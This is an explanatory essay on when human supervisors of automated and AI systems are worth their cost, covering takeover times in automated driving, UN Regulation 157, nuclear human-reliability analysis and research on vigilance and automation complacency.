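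| Sensitivity (d′) | Failures noticed | Needless shutdowns per 10,000 hours | Net benefit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 9 | −51 dollars |
| 3 | 53% | 18 | +195 dollars |
| 4.4 | 89% | 8 | +503 dollars |

The engineer with a sensitivity of 2 is not worth having, even with the best threshold. The engineer with a sensitivity of 3 is, but once the AI is ten times safer, the best threshold has them act on only 25% of failures instead of 53%. They would miss more failures despite being just as attentive, because a weak suspicion would no longer justify a shutdown.

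Many systems also raise alarms. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that a person supervising such a system should use a lower threshold when it has raised an alarm and a higher one when it has not. This is sensible if the alarm is informative, but the supervisor becomes less likely to catch failures that the alarm misses. The best threshold for accepting an AI's advice also depends on whether the person or the AI is more accurate, according to *Beyond AI advice* (2026).

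Real supervisors may use a different threshold without anyone noticing. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared systems that recommend an answer with systems that help users evaluate hypotheses. Overall accuracy was similar, but people who received recommendations required less evidence before deciding. Testing accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference, which matters when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

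The supervisor's own interests may also shift the threshold. In the model from *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), people accept an AI's answer if working out their own is not worth the effort, even when their own would more often be right. Similarly, if the reactor's managers criticise every needless shutdown but rarely discover a missed warning, the engineer has a personal reason to wait too long.

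### What published models assume

The closest predecessor of this calculation is in *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000), which uses expected values to decide whether a human or a machine should detect failures. The method needs the probability of failure, the chances of misses and false alarms for both the human and the machine, and the benefits of right decisions and harms of wrong ones. It chooses between the two, whereas the question here is whether to add a person to a machine that is already running.

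Some frameworks assign supervision by risk alone. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, recommend a human in the loop for high- and medium-risk systems and a human on the loop for low-risk ones. They acknowledge that review can delay urgent decisions, such as those in emergency medicine. But in the fast reactor case, a rule based only on risk would call for the most human involvement because the risk is high, even though a human decision nearly always comes too late.

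Other models assume that the person gets everything right. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) calculates the cost of sending some of an AI agent's decisions to a human. It adds a penalty for each error in the decisions the agent makes alone but none for decisions sent to the human, which amounts to setting d, t and r to 1 and w to 0. The penalty is also the same for every error, whether trivial or fatal. These assumptions may be acceptable for processing invoices, where a reviewer has time and most errors are of similar size, but they would greatly overstate the value of a hurried engineer.

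Systems with nearly the same accuracy can also need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make 76% of the results reliable, people had to review 39.2% of the cases for one system and 29.6% for the other. A buyer who compared only accuracy would not have known that one system needed about a third more review.

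Reviewing only selected cases can reduce this cost. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that the best policy in their setting let the AI decide when it was confident and gave the uncertain cases to people. Showing those people the AI's prediction added almost nothing. This approach works only if the AI's confidence is informative, and in the experiments by Xu and colleagues it barely was. No person would review a case in which the AI was confident but dangerously wrong.

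The reactor sum uses a constant failure rate, but one error by an AI agent can cause others. For example, a coding agent that misreads a test result may edit the wrong file and then base its next decision on the misleading outcome. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which earlier errors affect the chance of later ones. In records of coding agents, and in a separate set of test runs, models that used the history of earlier errors predicted later ones better than models that did not. The evidence is exploratory, and the coding sessions used to test the predictions contained only 52 incidents.

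Yan and colleagues then simulated a controller that could hand a project back and forth between a person and an AI. In the standard setting, a project that started under AI control spent 46.4% of its time under human control. That share fell to 0.9% when errors triggered further errors half as strongly, and rose to 73.6% when they did so one and a half times as strongly. Raising the fixed cost of human operation from 0.75 to 1.25 times its standard value cut the human share from 76.0% to 13.7%.

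These results suggest that supervision should increase after an error and decrease after a quiet period. But Yan and colleagues assume that the supervisor learns of incidents promptly, and they leave out emergencies that need an immediate override. Their model is more useful for deciding who should be in charge for the next hour than for handling a failure that leaves two seconds to act.

The cost of supervision can also make a human and a machine together a worse choice than either alone. Zanardelli (2025), in *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, found this in simulations of complex tasks when the gains from working together were smaller than the extra cost. The reactor calculation compares the supervised system only with the AI alone, so anyone deciding whether a plant should use AI at all would also need to calculate the result for an engineer without AI.

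### Rare failures are hard to count

The failure rate may be the hardest number to find. With the other original figures unchanged, the engineer is worth the cost if the AI fails more often than about once in 43,000 hours, or five years of continuous operation. But a reactor that fails once in 10,000 hours on average still has about a 42% chance of running for a year without a failure, so a first year without failures is little help in deciding whether to keep the engineer.

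As a rule of thumb, if a system has run for N hours without a failure, a 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/N per hour. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 hours would take 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years for one reactor. A fleet of 100 identical systems could do it in about four months. But the calculation assumes that the failure rate stays the same, so a software update or unfamiliar operating conditions can make the earlier record less relevant.

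Road vehicles have the same problem. Hickert and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, note that proving the safety of a fully autonomous vehicle remains an open problem because many dangerous situations are rare and unpredictable. They also report that Cruise's robotaxis in San Francisco triggered a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles on average. That figure is useful for staffing, but it does not measure dangerous failures, because some interventions may have helped vehicles that were safely stopped.

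Failure rates are even harder to estimate for AI agents, because people use them for tasks that nobody specified in advance. Developers cannot list every sequence of actions that might go wrong, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out, and testing long tasks is expensive. An organisation should therefore calculate the supervisor's net benefit for a range of plausible failure rates. If the supervisor is worth having across the whole range, the exact rate hardly matters. If the net benefit is positive at some rates and negative at others, the organisation should treat the answer as unknown.

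### The factors affect one another

Changing one number at a time can mislead because a real change often affects several. Suppose visibility is good in 90% of a vehicle's operating hours and poor in 10%. The supervisor would notice 95% of failures in good visibility but only 45% in poor visibility, an average of 90% when weighted by operating hours. But if 80% of the failures happen in poor visibility, the supervisor notices only 55% of them. With the other figures from the reactor example, this would cut the net benefit from 498 to 246 dollars an hour. The right value of d is the share of actual failures that the supervisor notices, and a test under ordinary conditions may greatly overestimate it.

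Time pressure can also affect how well people act. In driving experiments, *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025) found that people who had too little time often did not make the choice that their own assessment of gains and losses favoured. They often chose to avoid a collision when the car suggested otherwise, which sometimes wasted time. Having less time may therefore reduce both t and r and increase w, so the example in which only t falls, to 5%, is probably too optimistic.

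A safer AI may also make its supervisor less effective, partly because people tend to watch a reliable machine less closely. Skills can fade too. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models a worker who learns by dealing with AI failures and loses skill when not engaged in the work. The smallest share of the work in which the person must stay engaged to keep their skill is:

Minimum share = γ / (φ × π + γ)

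Here γ is the rate at which skill fades, φ is the rate at which a person gains it from handling failures, and π is the AI's failure rate. Suppose φ is ten times γ. If the AI fails in 10% of cases, the person must stay engaged in half of the work. If it fails in 1%, they must stay engaged in 91%, which removes much of the reason for using the AI. Training in a simulator could provide some of the missing practice, but its cost would then have to be included in c.

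Keeping a supervisor attentive may also cost more as the AI improves. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, consider a worker who checks AI output for an employer who can see only whether the final answers are correct. If the AI is nearly always right, careful checking hardly changes the number of correct answers, so it hardly changes the worker's pay. If pay is proportional to correct answers, the payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Making the AI ten times safer would raise that payment at least tenfold, while reducing the loss the worker could prevent by nine-tenths.

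More elaborate accuracy-based payments can slow this growth in the cost of supervision but cannot stop it. Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors and paying a bonus for catching them, so that checking is rewarded even when real errors are rare. Their result applies to workers who compare pay with effort. An engineer who would be injured in an explosion has other reasons to watch the reactor, so in practice the cost need not rise this fast.

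Sending more actions to a human reviewer can also weaken supervision. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a filter that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. In its model, the reviewer tires, so sending five hundred can produce the worse outcome, and the safest policy sends only some actions for review. This result comes from a model, not an experiment with people, but it shows why lowering the threshold for alerts may not catch more failures.

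### Lives, rights and catastrophes

The calculation needs a figure for every loss, including deaths. Governments often put a monetary value on reducing the risk of death, for example when they decide whether to rebuild a dangerous junction. You can instead count expected deaths separately from money. This avoids putting a price on a life, but somebody must still decide how much to spend on supervision to prevent one death.

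An average also doesn't show who is harmed. A needless emergency stop may injure a passenger, while a successful one saves a pedestrian. The net benefit adds the two together, but the passenger may reasonably object to being put at risk. Rights are even harder to include, because a prisoner who is wrongly refused parole suffers an injustice even if the system makes fewer mistakes overall. According to *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires supervision to be proportionate to the system's autonomy, its context of use, and the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A negative net benefit therefore doesn't remove a legal duty to supervise the system, or the need for someone with authority to change its goal.

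Average loss is not an adequate measure of catastrophic failures. Suppose one failure always causes 10 million dollars of damage, while another usually causes none but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 10 billion. Both have the same average loss, so they count equally in the sum. But a company might survive many of the smaller losses over the years and be destroyed by a single large one. If the large one also killed people, no later savings would compensate them.

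One response is to give large losses extra weight. Yan and colleagues include a penalty based partly on squared losses, which would count the rare 10-billion-dollar failure a thousand times as heavily as the certain 10-million-dollar one. Data can't determine the weight of this penalty, because it is a choice about how much risk to accept. They also assume that checking changes how often incidents happen but not how severe they are, so their model cannot represent a supervisor who fails to prevent an accident but limits the damage.

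Another response is to set a limit on catastrophic risk before calculating the net benefit. If a supervised reactor still has an unacceptable chance of destroying the neighbourhood, its operator should not run it in that form, even if the supervisor saves far more than they cost. The calculation can then help the operator choose between arrangements that stay within the limit.

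## How long does a person need to take over?

The chance of acting in time (t in the reactor calculation) is the share of failures in which the response time is shorter than the available time. Both times vary from one failure to the next, so t depends on how much their distributions overlap, and comparing only the two averages can be badly misleading.

Suppose a vehicle's supervisor responds in 2 seconds in 80% of failures but takes 7 seconds in the other 20%, perhaps because they had looked away. The average response time is 3 seconds. The time available to take over is 12, 4 or 1 seconds, depending on the failure, and averages 8.5 seconds. Going by the averages, the supervisor has 5.5 seconds to spare. The table shows how often they are too late if slow responses are equally common in every kind of failure.

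| Available time | Share of failures | Usual response (2 seconds) | Slow response (7 seconds) | Too late, as a share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 60% | In time | In time | 0% |
| 4 seconds | 30% | In time | Too late | 6% |
| 1 second | 10% | Too late | Too late | 10% |

The supervisor is too late in 16% of failures, so t is 0.84. The averages are also a poor guide to which changes would help. Cutting the usual response from 2 seconds to 1.5 would lower the average response time but prevent no accidents. Cutting the slow response from 7 seconds to 3.5 would reduce late responses from 16% to 10%. Sensors that turned the 1-second failures into 4-second ones would reduce late responses from 16% to 8%.

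The time a supervisor needs may also be related to the time a failure leaves. If every slow response came in a failure that left 4 seconds, for example because fog hid the obstacle from both the car and the supervisor, the supervisor would be too late in 30% of failures. If supervisors always managed the quick response when they had only 4 seconds, they would be too late in 10%. Experiments with drivers suggest that people do hurry when time is short, although they don't always drive well when hurrying.

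### How quickly do drivers respond?

Most measurements of takeover time come from research on cars that drive themselves for a while and then return control to the driver. In a typical experiment, a volunteer in a driving simulator reads or plays a game while the car drives. Then a takeover request sounds because, say, a crashed vehicle is blocking the lane. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies, with 4,556 participants in total. It defined takeover time as the time from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver steered, braked or pressed a button.

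Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to take over, but the 520 figures behind that average ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Each figure is itself an average for a group of drivers under one experimental condition, so individual drivers must have varied even more. People who had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. The slowest group, which had a 60-second countdown, took almost 20 seconds.

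Those slow drivers could probably have responded faster. When researchers gave people more time in otherwise identical conditions, the average takeover time rose by 1.35 seconds. Drivers who have time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seating position first. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish a driver's ability to respond quickly from the motivation to do so. They found no consistent effect of age, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people around 70. One explanation they suggest is that older drivers react more slowly but are more cautious, so they take over quickly even when there is no need to hurry.

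Drivers took 1.33 seconds longer to take over when they were holding a device, but only 0.29 seconds longer when they were doing a visual task that left their hands free. Moving the arms back to the controls can take longer than perceiving and understanding the request. In a handful of studies, drivers took over 1.41 seconds sooner when they could hear or feel the request than when it was purely visual, and drivers with their eyes closed took 1.19 seconds longer than alert ones.

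Practice also had a large effect. People responded one second faster on their second takeover, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions. An ordinary driver may go months without a takeover request, so the published averages probably underestimate how long that driver would need.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that estimates each factor's effect while holding the others constant. The baseline case is a driver who doesn't have to watch the road and is doing a hands-free visual task when an audible request to take over signals an immediate risk of collision. No other road users are near enough to matter.

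| Change from the starting case | Estimated average takeover time |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.15 seconds |
| The driver is responsible for watching the road | 1.62 seconds |
| The request includes vibration as well as sound | 1.80 seconds |
| The driver has no visual task | 1.95 seconds |
| The driver has to allow for other road users | 2.58 seconds |
| The request makes no sound | 2.66 seconds |
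| The driver is holding a device | 2.71 seconds |
| The situation is not urgent | 3.43 seconds |

The effects multiply in this model. A driver who is holding a phone and also has to allow for other traffic would need about 3.25 seconds on average to take over. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers 90 metres in that time.

None of these figures describes the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Studies usually left out participants who never responded, which makes the average times look faster than they should. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer, but they warn against using their results to estimate crash risk or to decide how much time is safe.

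Takeover times can vary considerably. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, lists an experiment in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, which is common for response times and has a long tail of slow ones, about 8% of takeovers would last longer than 7 seconds and about 1% longer than 10. The situation was not urgent, so some of these drivers could presumably have taken over faster. But if a car allowed 7 seconds because the average was 4.33, the slowest drivers would have to hurry to take over in time.

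Nearly all of the studies in the 2019 meta-analysis used simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported on real roads. The manufacturers' test drivers were presumably watching for failures, so their short times are weak evidence that simulators exaggerate how long an owner watching a film would need.

### Holding the wheel and understanding the road

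Liang and colleagues found that researchers measure takeover time in two ways. Some measure until the driver is physically ready, for example with their hands back on the wheel, though a driver can reach this point without knowing why the car has returned control. Others measure until the driver first deliberately tries to control the car, which they usually infer from a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way down. The time to physical readiness varies little between situations, perhaps because reaching for the wheel is largely a reflex.

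The review uses the later moment and calls it the driver's first conscious input. That is the better choice for studying control, but a startled driver who swerves blindly also turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees. Crossing that threshold shows that the driver has begun to act, but not that they have regained situation awareness. The meta-analysis has the same limitation because it counts steering, braking and button presses. Takeover times therefore tend to understate the full response time, which includes understanding the situation and deciding what to do.

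Some drivers evidently act before they understand the situation. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which people with little time or a high mental workload responded quickly but dangerously, with violent braking or steering. A widely used allowance of 7 seconds comes from a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, which found that drivers had poor situation awareness even with that much time. A fast average response may be a sign of danger, because people respond fastest in emergencies.

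Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, tried to measure awareness directly. In a simulator at Delft University of Technology, 57 drivers each received nine requests to take over on a motorway at 100 kilometres an hour, each 7 seconds before they would have hit a crash ahead. Traffic was absent, moderate or dense. Until each request, the drivers did a memory task at one of three levels of difficulty, comparing the position of a moving blue box with its earlier positions. The researchers used eye movements and a questionnaire after each takeover to estimate situation awareness and spare capacity, which is the difference between what a driver can handle and what the situation demands.

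Across 466 usable takeovers, drivers with better situation awareness responded faster, especially in their reflexive movements, but spare mental capacity had more effect overall on how well they carried out the takeover. A driver may therefore notice a crash ahead at once and still change lanes badly because the traffic overwhelms them. The evidence is only suggestive, since drivers rated their own awareness after seeing how the takeover went, and those who had just avoided a crash smoothly may have overestimated how much they had understood.

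Studies of supervisors therefore need to measure both how soon the person acts and how often that action is right, which is r in the net-benefit calculation. Most studies measure only one of these. A warning that gets people to brake half a second sooner raises t, but it could lower r if they brake before checking what is behind them.

### How much warning is enough?

Researchers call the time that a car gives its driver the time budget. When there is an obstacle ahead, the budget runs from the takeover request to the moment of collision. The available time is shorter, because a car that is still travelling at full speed one second before the collision cannot stop. If the driver brakes steadily, the latest moment at which they can start is:

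Latest start = time budget − speed / (2 × deceleration)

Suppose a driver travelling at 100 kilometres an hour (27.8 metres per second) is 7 seconds from an obstacle. To stop in time, they must start braking within 5.3 seconds if they brake hard, at 8 metres per second squared, or within 3.5 seconds if they brake more gently, at 4 metres per second squared. A driver who needs 4 seconds to take over could therefore stop in time, but only by braking hard enough to alarm any driver behind.

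This helps explain why the recommended budgets are so much longer than the average takeover. The budgets recommended in the experiments that Liang and colleagues review range from 5 to 15 seconds. Subtracting the takeover times from these budgets leaves what Liang and colleagues call the takeover buffer. It averages 6 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds, and gives the driver time to complete the manoeuvre after first touching the controls.

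The recommendations differ partly because the experimenters had different goals. One team wanted a time budget that was safe without being wasteful and settled on 10 seconds. Another asked older people how they felt and found that they preferred 45 seconds to 15. In an experiment at only 60 kilometres an hour, average takeover times rose from 2.07 seconds with a 3-second budget to just 3.08 with a 15-second one. The researchers recommended 15 seconds, though they would have had no reason to prefer it to 7 based on takeover time alone.

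More warning is not always better. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm because they see nothing wrong, or go back to what they were doing. Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes first improve as the budget grows and then get worse once it is unnecessarily long, although they don't put a figure on the turning point. For this reason, they propose budgets that adapt to the driver and the traffic:

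Time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The car would predict the takeover time from the traffic, the driver's gaze and hand position, and similar signs. Sensors that detect whether someone is holding the wheel are already reliable, but measurements of mental state, such as those from heart-rate trackers, are still experimental and prone to interference.

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) used the same design of 57 drivers and nine takeovers to find how much buffer to add to the time a driver needs to take over. Dense traffic worsened every measure. Drivers felt less safe, braked and steered harder, and came closer to a collision, even though the budget was 7 seconds throughout. Safety and comfort were best with buffers of about 5 to 6 seconds, so a driver likely to need 3 seconds would get a budget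 of 8 or 9.

This result is ambiguous because the time budget never changed, so only drivers who responded within 1 to 2 seconds had a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds. They may have done well because they had more time left, or because quick drivers are better at takeovers. An earlier experiment avoided this problem by offering drivers buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, and they preferred 4. A buffer of 4 to 6 seconds seems a reasonable working figure, but a trial on real roads could easily change it.

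An adaptive system also can't give the driver more time than the car's sensors allow. At 130 kilometres an hour, the car must recognise an obstacle 325 metres ahead to give the driver 9 seconds. If its sensors detect the obstacle at 150 metres, the driver has about 4 seconds, however long the system predicts they need. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend longer-range sensors or messages between vehicles over new kinds of alarm. Better prediction can help the car choose when to warn of something it has already detected, such as roadworks on the map, but it can't help with a failure that nobody foresaw.

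### The ten-second rule

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the best-known legal time limit for a takeover. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane at up to 130 kilometres an hour without further input from the driver. These systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The driver can do other things meanwhile, but must remain available to take over.

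When the system can't continue, it issues a "transition demand". For something unexpected, such as a load that has fallen from a lorry, it must do so as soon as it detects the problem. The car then keeps driving and may slow down. The warning must become more insistent within 4 seconds of the start of the demand. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, but normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand started.

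The manoeuvre must bring the car to a standstill in the safest place the car can reach. That may be the hard shoulder if the system can change lanes, and otherwise is usually the car's own lane. The car switches on its hazard lights and is meant to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. The driver can still take over while it slows down. Once it has stopped, it must not move off again without manual input.

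For an event the system knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must demand a takeover early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. At a constant 130 kilometres an hour, the car travels 361 metres during a 10-second wait for the driver, then another 163 metres while braking. The demand therefore has to come more than half a kilometre before the exit.

The 10 seconds are the shortest time the car must normally wait before it starts to stop by itself, although people often describe them as the time the driver has to prevent an accident. The car remains responsible for the driving while it waits, so if a collision becomes imminent after 3 seconds, it must brake or swerve immediately. A driver who failed to respond would have crashed in the simulator experiments, but under the regulation should end up in a stationary car with its hazard lights on. This is still dangerous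 on a motorway, though much less so than crashing. The supervisor's response time matters less because the system has a safe fallback state.

The 10 seconds don't apply to a severe failure, such as a loss of power or a fault in the brakes. The car may then start the minimum risk manoeuvre at once. If it can no longer meet the regulation's other requirements, it need only aim to return control safely. The driver has whatever time the failure leaves. These failures should be very rare, but they are the ones in which the driver's response matters most. The rule also doesn't help when the system misses a danger, because then it issues no demand.

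The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available. At least two signs, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, must each have shown this within the last 30 seconds. If they haven't, the car warns the driver, and it must issue a transition demand after at most 15 seconds of warning. It must also issue a demand if the driver unfastens the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. When a demand begins, any film on the car's own display stops. The availability checks show that the driver is awake and in position, but a driver who blinks and moves their head while listening to a podcast can pass them without knowing what the traffic is doing.

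This version of the regulation took effect in January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), a page that tracks the amendments, summarises four later supplements covering topics such as lane changes, electromagnetic interference and restarting the engine. It mentions no change to the 10 seconds. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation and further amendments in January 2026.

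In June 2026 a UN forum approved broader rules, the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of them is a draft regulation that the United Nations (2026) has sent to the parties for objections. It will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can't take effect before late January 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group have proposed that when there is too little time for a handover, an automated driving system should fall back by itself without starting one. That would make comparing response time with available time an explicit legal test.

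### When there are minutes instead of seconds

In a nuclear control room, the hard part of responding is usually working out what is wrong, and reaching the controls takes only a small part of the response time. Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* sets out a method called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction) for estimating how likely operators are to make mistakes. For an abnormal event, the analyst takes the time between the first alarm and the point when it is too late to prevent damage, then subtracts the time the remedy takes. The remainder is the time available for diagnosis. A curve then gives the chance that the crew will fail to diagnose the event correctly within that time. This chance is very high at first and falls steeply as the minutes pass.

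Suppose a crew has 30 minutes to restore cooling. If it can start a pump from the control room in 2 minutes, it has 28 minutes for diagnosis. If someone has to walk to another building and open a valve by hand, which takes 20 minutes, the crew has only 10 minutes for diagnosis and is much more likely to fail. Moving the valve's control into the control room could help more than training the crew to diagnose faults faster.

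The method allows for understanding to take time or not happen at all, which most takeover studies leave out. A comparable curve for driving would show how likely a driver is to have understood the situation after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. This would be more useful for designing takeover requests than another average of how long drivers take to first touch the brake.

The numbers on such curves are much less certain than the principle. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) acknowledges that many conventional methods for analysing human reliability lack a strong basis in data, and that the uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect its decisions. Serious accidents are too rare to provide many observations, and simulators are an imperfect substitute because crews in them expect something to go wrong.

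Extra time also helps only if the supervisor has accurate information. At the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979, operators had enough time to discover that a relief valve had stuck open, but they failed to do so for more than two hours, partly because a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. An AI system that reports its own condition wrongly could mislead its supervisor in the same way.

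Safety analysts at chemical plants apply a similar test when they decide whether to rely on an operator. They list the separate protections against an accident, such as a relief valve or an automatic shutdown, and estimate how much each one reduces the risk. They can count, or "credit", a person's response to an alarm only if that person has enough time to detect the problem, diagnose it and act. The alarm must also be independent of whatever caused the problem. If the AI controlling a reactor acts on a false reading from a faulty temperature sensor, an alarm that uses the same sensor won't sound, so analysts can't credit the operator's response to it.

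Suppose an alarm sounds 15 minutes before a reactor would explode. The reactor keeps heating for 4 minutes after the engineer opens the emergency cooling valve, so the valve has to be open within 11 minutes of the alarm. The engineer needs 1 minute to notice the alarm, 5 to diagnose the problem and 6 to reach the valve and open it. That adds up to 12 minutes, so the analyst should not count the engineer's response as a safeguard.

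Setting the alarm to a lower temperature might give the engineer another 10 minutes, though it would also cause more false alarms. If the engineer then succeeded in nine cases out of ten, the expected rate of explosions would fall from one in 10,000 hours to one in 100,000.

A strict pass-or-fail rule is cruder than comparing how two distributions overlap. An engineer who usually needs 12 minutes will sometimes manage in 10, and one who usually needs 9 will sometimes take 13. But the rule is useful because it stops a company from counting on a response that would succeed only if everything went well.

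### What a person can still do at each time scale

The table sorts examples by how much time is available. The times are rough orders of magnitude, and each role assumes that the person promptly notices the first sign of trouble, which is far from certain after hours of watching a system that hardly ever fails. Where people are too slow, the protection has to be automatic.

| Available time | Example | Role that a person can still play |
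|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | A short circuit on a power line | Set the automatic circuit breaker in advance and investigate afterwards |
| About 1 second | A pedestrian steps out in front of a shuttle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour | Brake, if already watching the road with a foot near the pedal; a remote supervisor can do nothing |
| 5 to 10 seconds | A crashed vehicle blocks the lane of an automated car on a motorway | Take over after a warning, provided that the car can brake or stop by itself if the driver doesn't |
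| A minute or two | A breathing tube comes loose in intensive care | Carry out a practised response, if a trained person is close to the patient |
| Several minutes | A warning system reports a missile attack, as in Petrov's case | Compare the alarm with independent evidence, but not trace its cause |
| Tens of minutes | A chemical reactor slowly overheats | Diagnose the fault with colleagues, follow a procedure and check that it has worked |
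| Hours or longer | A hospital uses AI to read a routine scan | Approve or reject each result, after a second opinion if necessary |

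## Do people notice when a usually reliable AI fails?

A quick response is useless if the supervisor doesn't notice the failure, and people are often bad at noticing failures in a machine that nearly always works. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave the classic explanation, using examples from industrial plants and flight decks. Designers automate as much as they can, often because they consider the human operator unreliable. Automation then makes both of the operator's remaining jobs harder: doing the tasks that the designers didn't know how to automate, and watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

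Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator who adjusts a plant by hand makes few changes, and the output moves smoothly to the new level. After a long period of only watching, the same person may overshoot and overcorrect, making the output swing back and forth. They then can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from their own adjustments. Something has usually gone wrong when a takeover is necessary, so the operator needs more skill than during normal operation.

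The operator also knows less about the current state of the plant. People who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who takes over from a computer in a hurry must decide without that preparation.

Bainbridge's paper makes an argument and does not report an experiment. It covers several weaknesses that other researchers have measured separately: people pay less attention when they only watch, miss rare events, defer to a machine that is usually right, and lose skills they do not use.

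### Attention falls when little happens

Bainbridge relied on experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth began during the Second World War, after the Royal Air Force became concerned that radar operators were missing targets. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and had to report when it occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed roughly one in six of these double jumps during the first half-hour and about one in four during the rest of a two-hour session, although the task had not changed. They still caught most of the jumps after two hours, so Bainbridge went too far in concluding that nobody, however motivated, can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

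A supervisor's other work can affect whether they notice failures as much as boredom does. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed high for some participants, stayed low for others, and switched between the two every ten minutes for the rest.

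After about 20 minutes, the people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very well, whether or not the reliability varied. Evidently they could see the failures, but steering and managing the fuel took up their attention when they had to do those too. Constant reliability also seems to have mattered more than high reliability, because some of the constant automation was not very reliable. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) later tested more dependable automation and found that people monitored it less well as its reliability rose.

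Calling these people complacent may be unfair. The psychologist Neville Moray objected that someone with three tasks should rarely check the one that rarely needs attention, so missing a failure does not prove that they checked it too rarely. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey explained complacency largely by how people divide their attention between competing tasks. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it.

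People who only monitored did well, but in 30-minute sessions with enough failures to measure detection. The supervisor of a mature AI system may wait months for a failure. An employer who gives that supervisor paperwork to fill the time may recreate the conditions in which detection was worst.

How much of the task the machine does also matters. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments on the degree of automation, which is low if a machine only gathers or analyses information and higher if it also selects an action or carries it out. With more automation, people performed better and usually had less work while the machine functioned properly, but they performed worse when it failed and had less situation awareness. The harm was most likely once the machine moved from analysing information to selecting actions. This would mean that someone reading a medical scan is more likely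 to catch an AI's error if the AI marks a suspicious area than if it recommends a diagnosis.

Onnasch and colleagues counted statistically significant effects but did not estimate their average size, so their result shows the direction of the effect but gives no number for the reactor calculation. The effect may also depend on the setting. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested professional operators in a realistic nuclear control room simulator and did not find the expected trade-off. Unlike student volunteers in a laboratory, those operators had long training and knew the plant thoroughly. More automation therefore does not always make people worse at handling failures, but a company should not assume that its own staff are an exception.

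### Rare failures are easier to miss

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms with known cancers into radiologists' ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a set where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

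Part of this change is reasonable, because the best threshold for intervening rises as failures become rarer. People also tend to give up sooner when they search for rare things. Neither change means that they have lost the ability to recognise what they are looking for, which is why radiologists can do excellent work in a test but perform much less well in the clinic.

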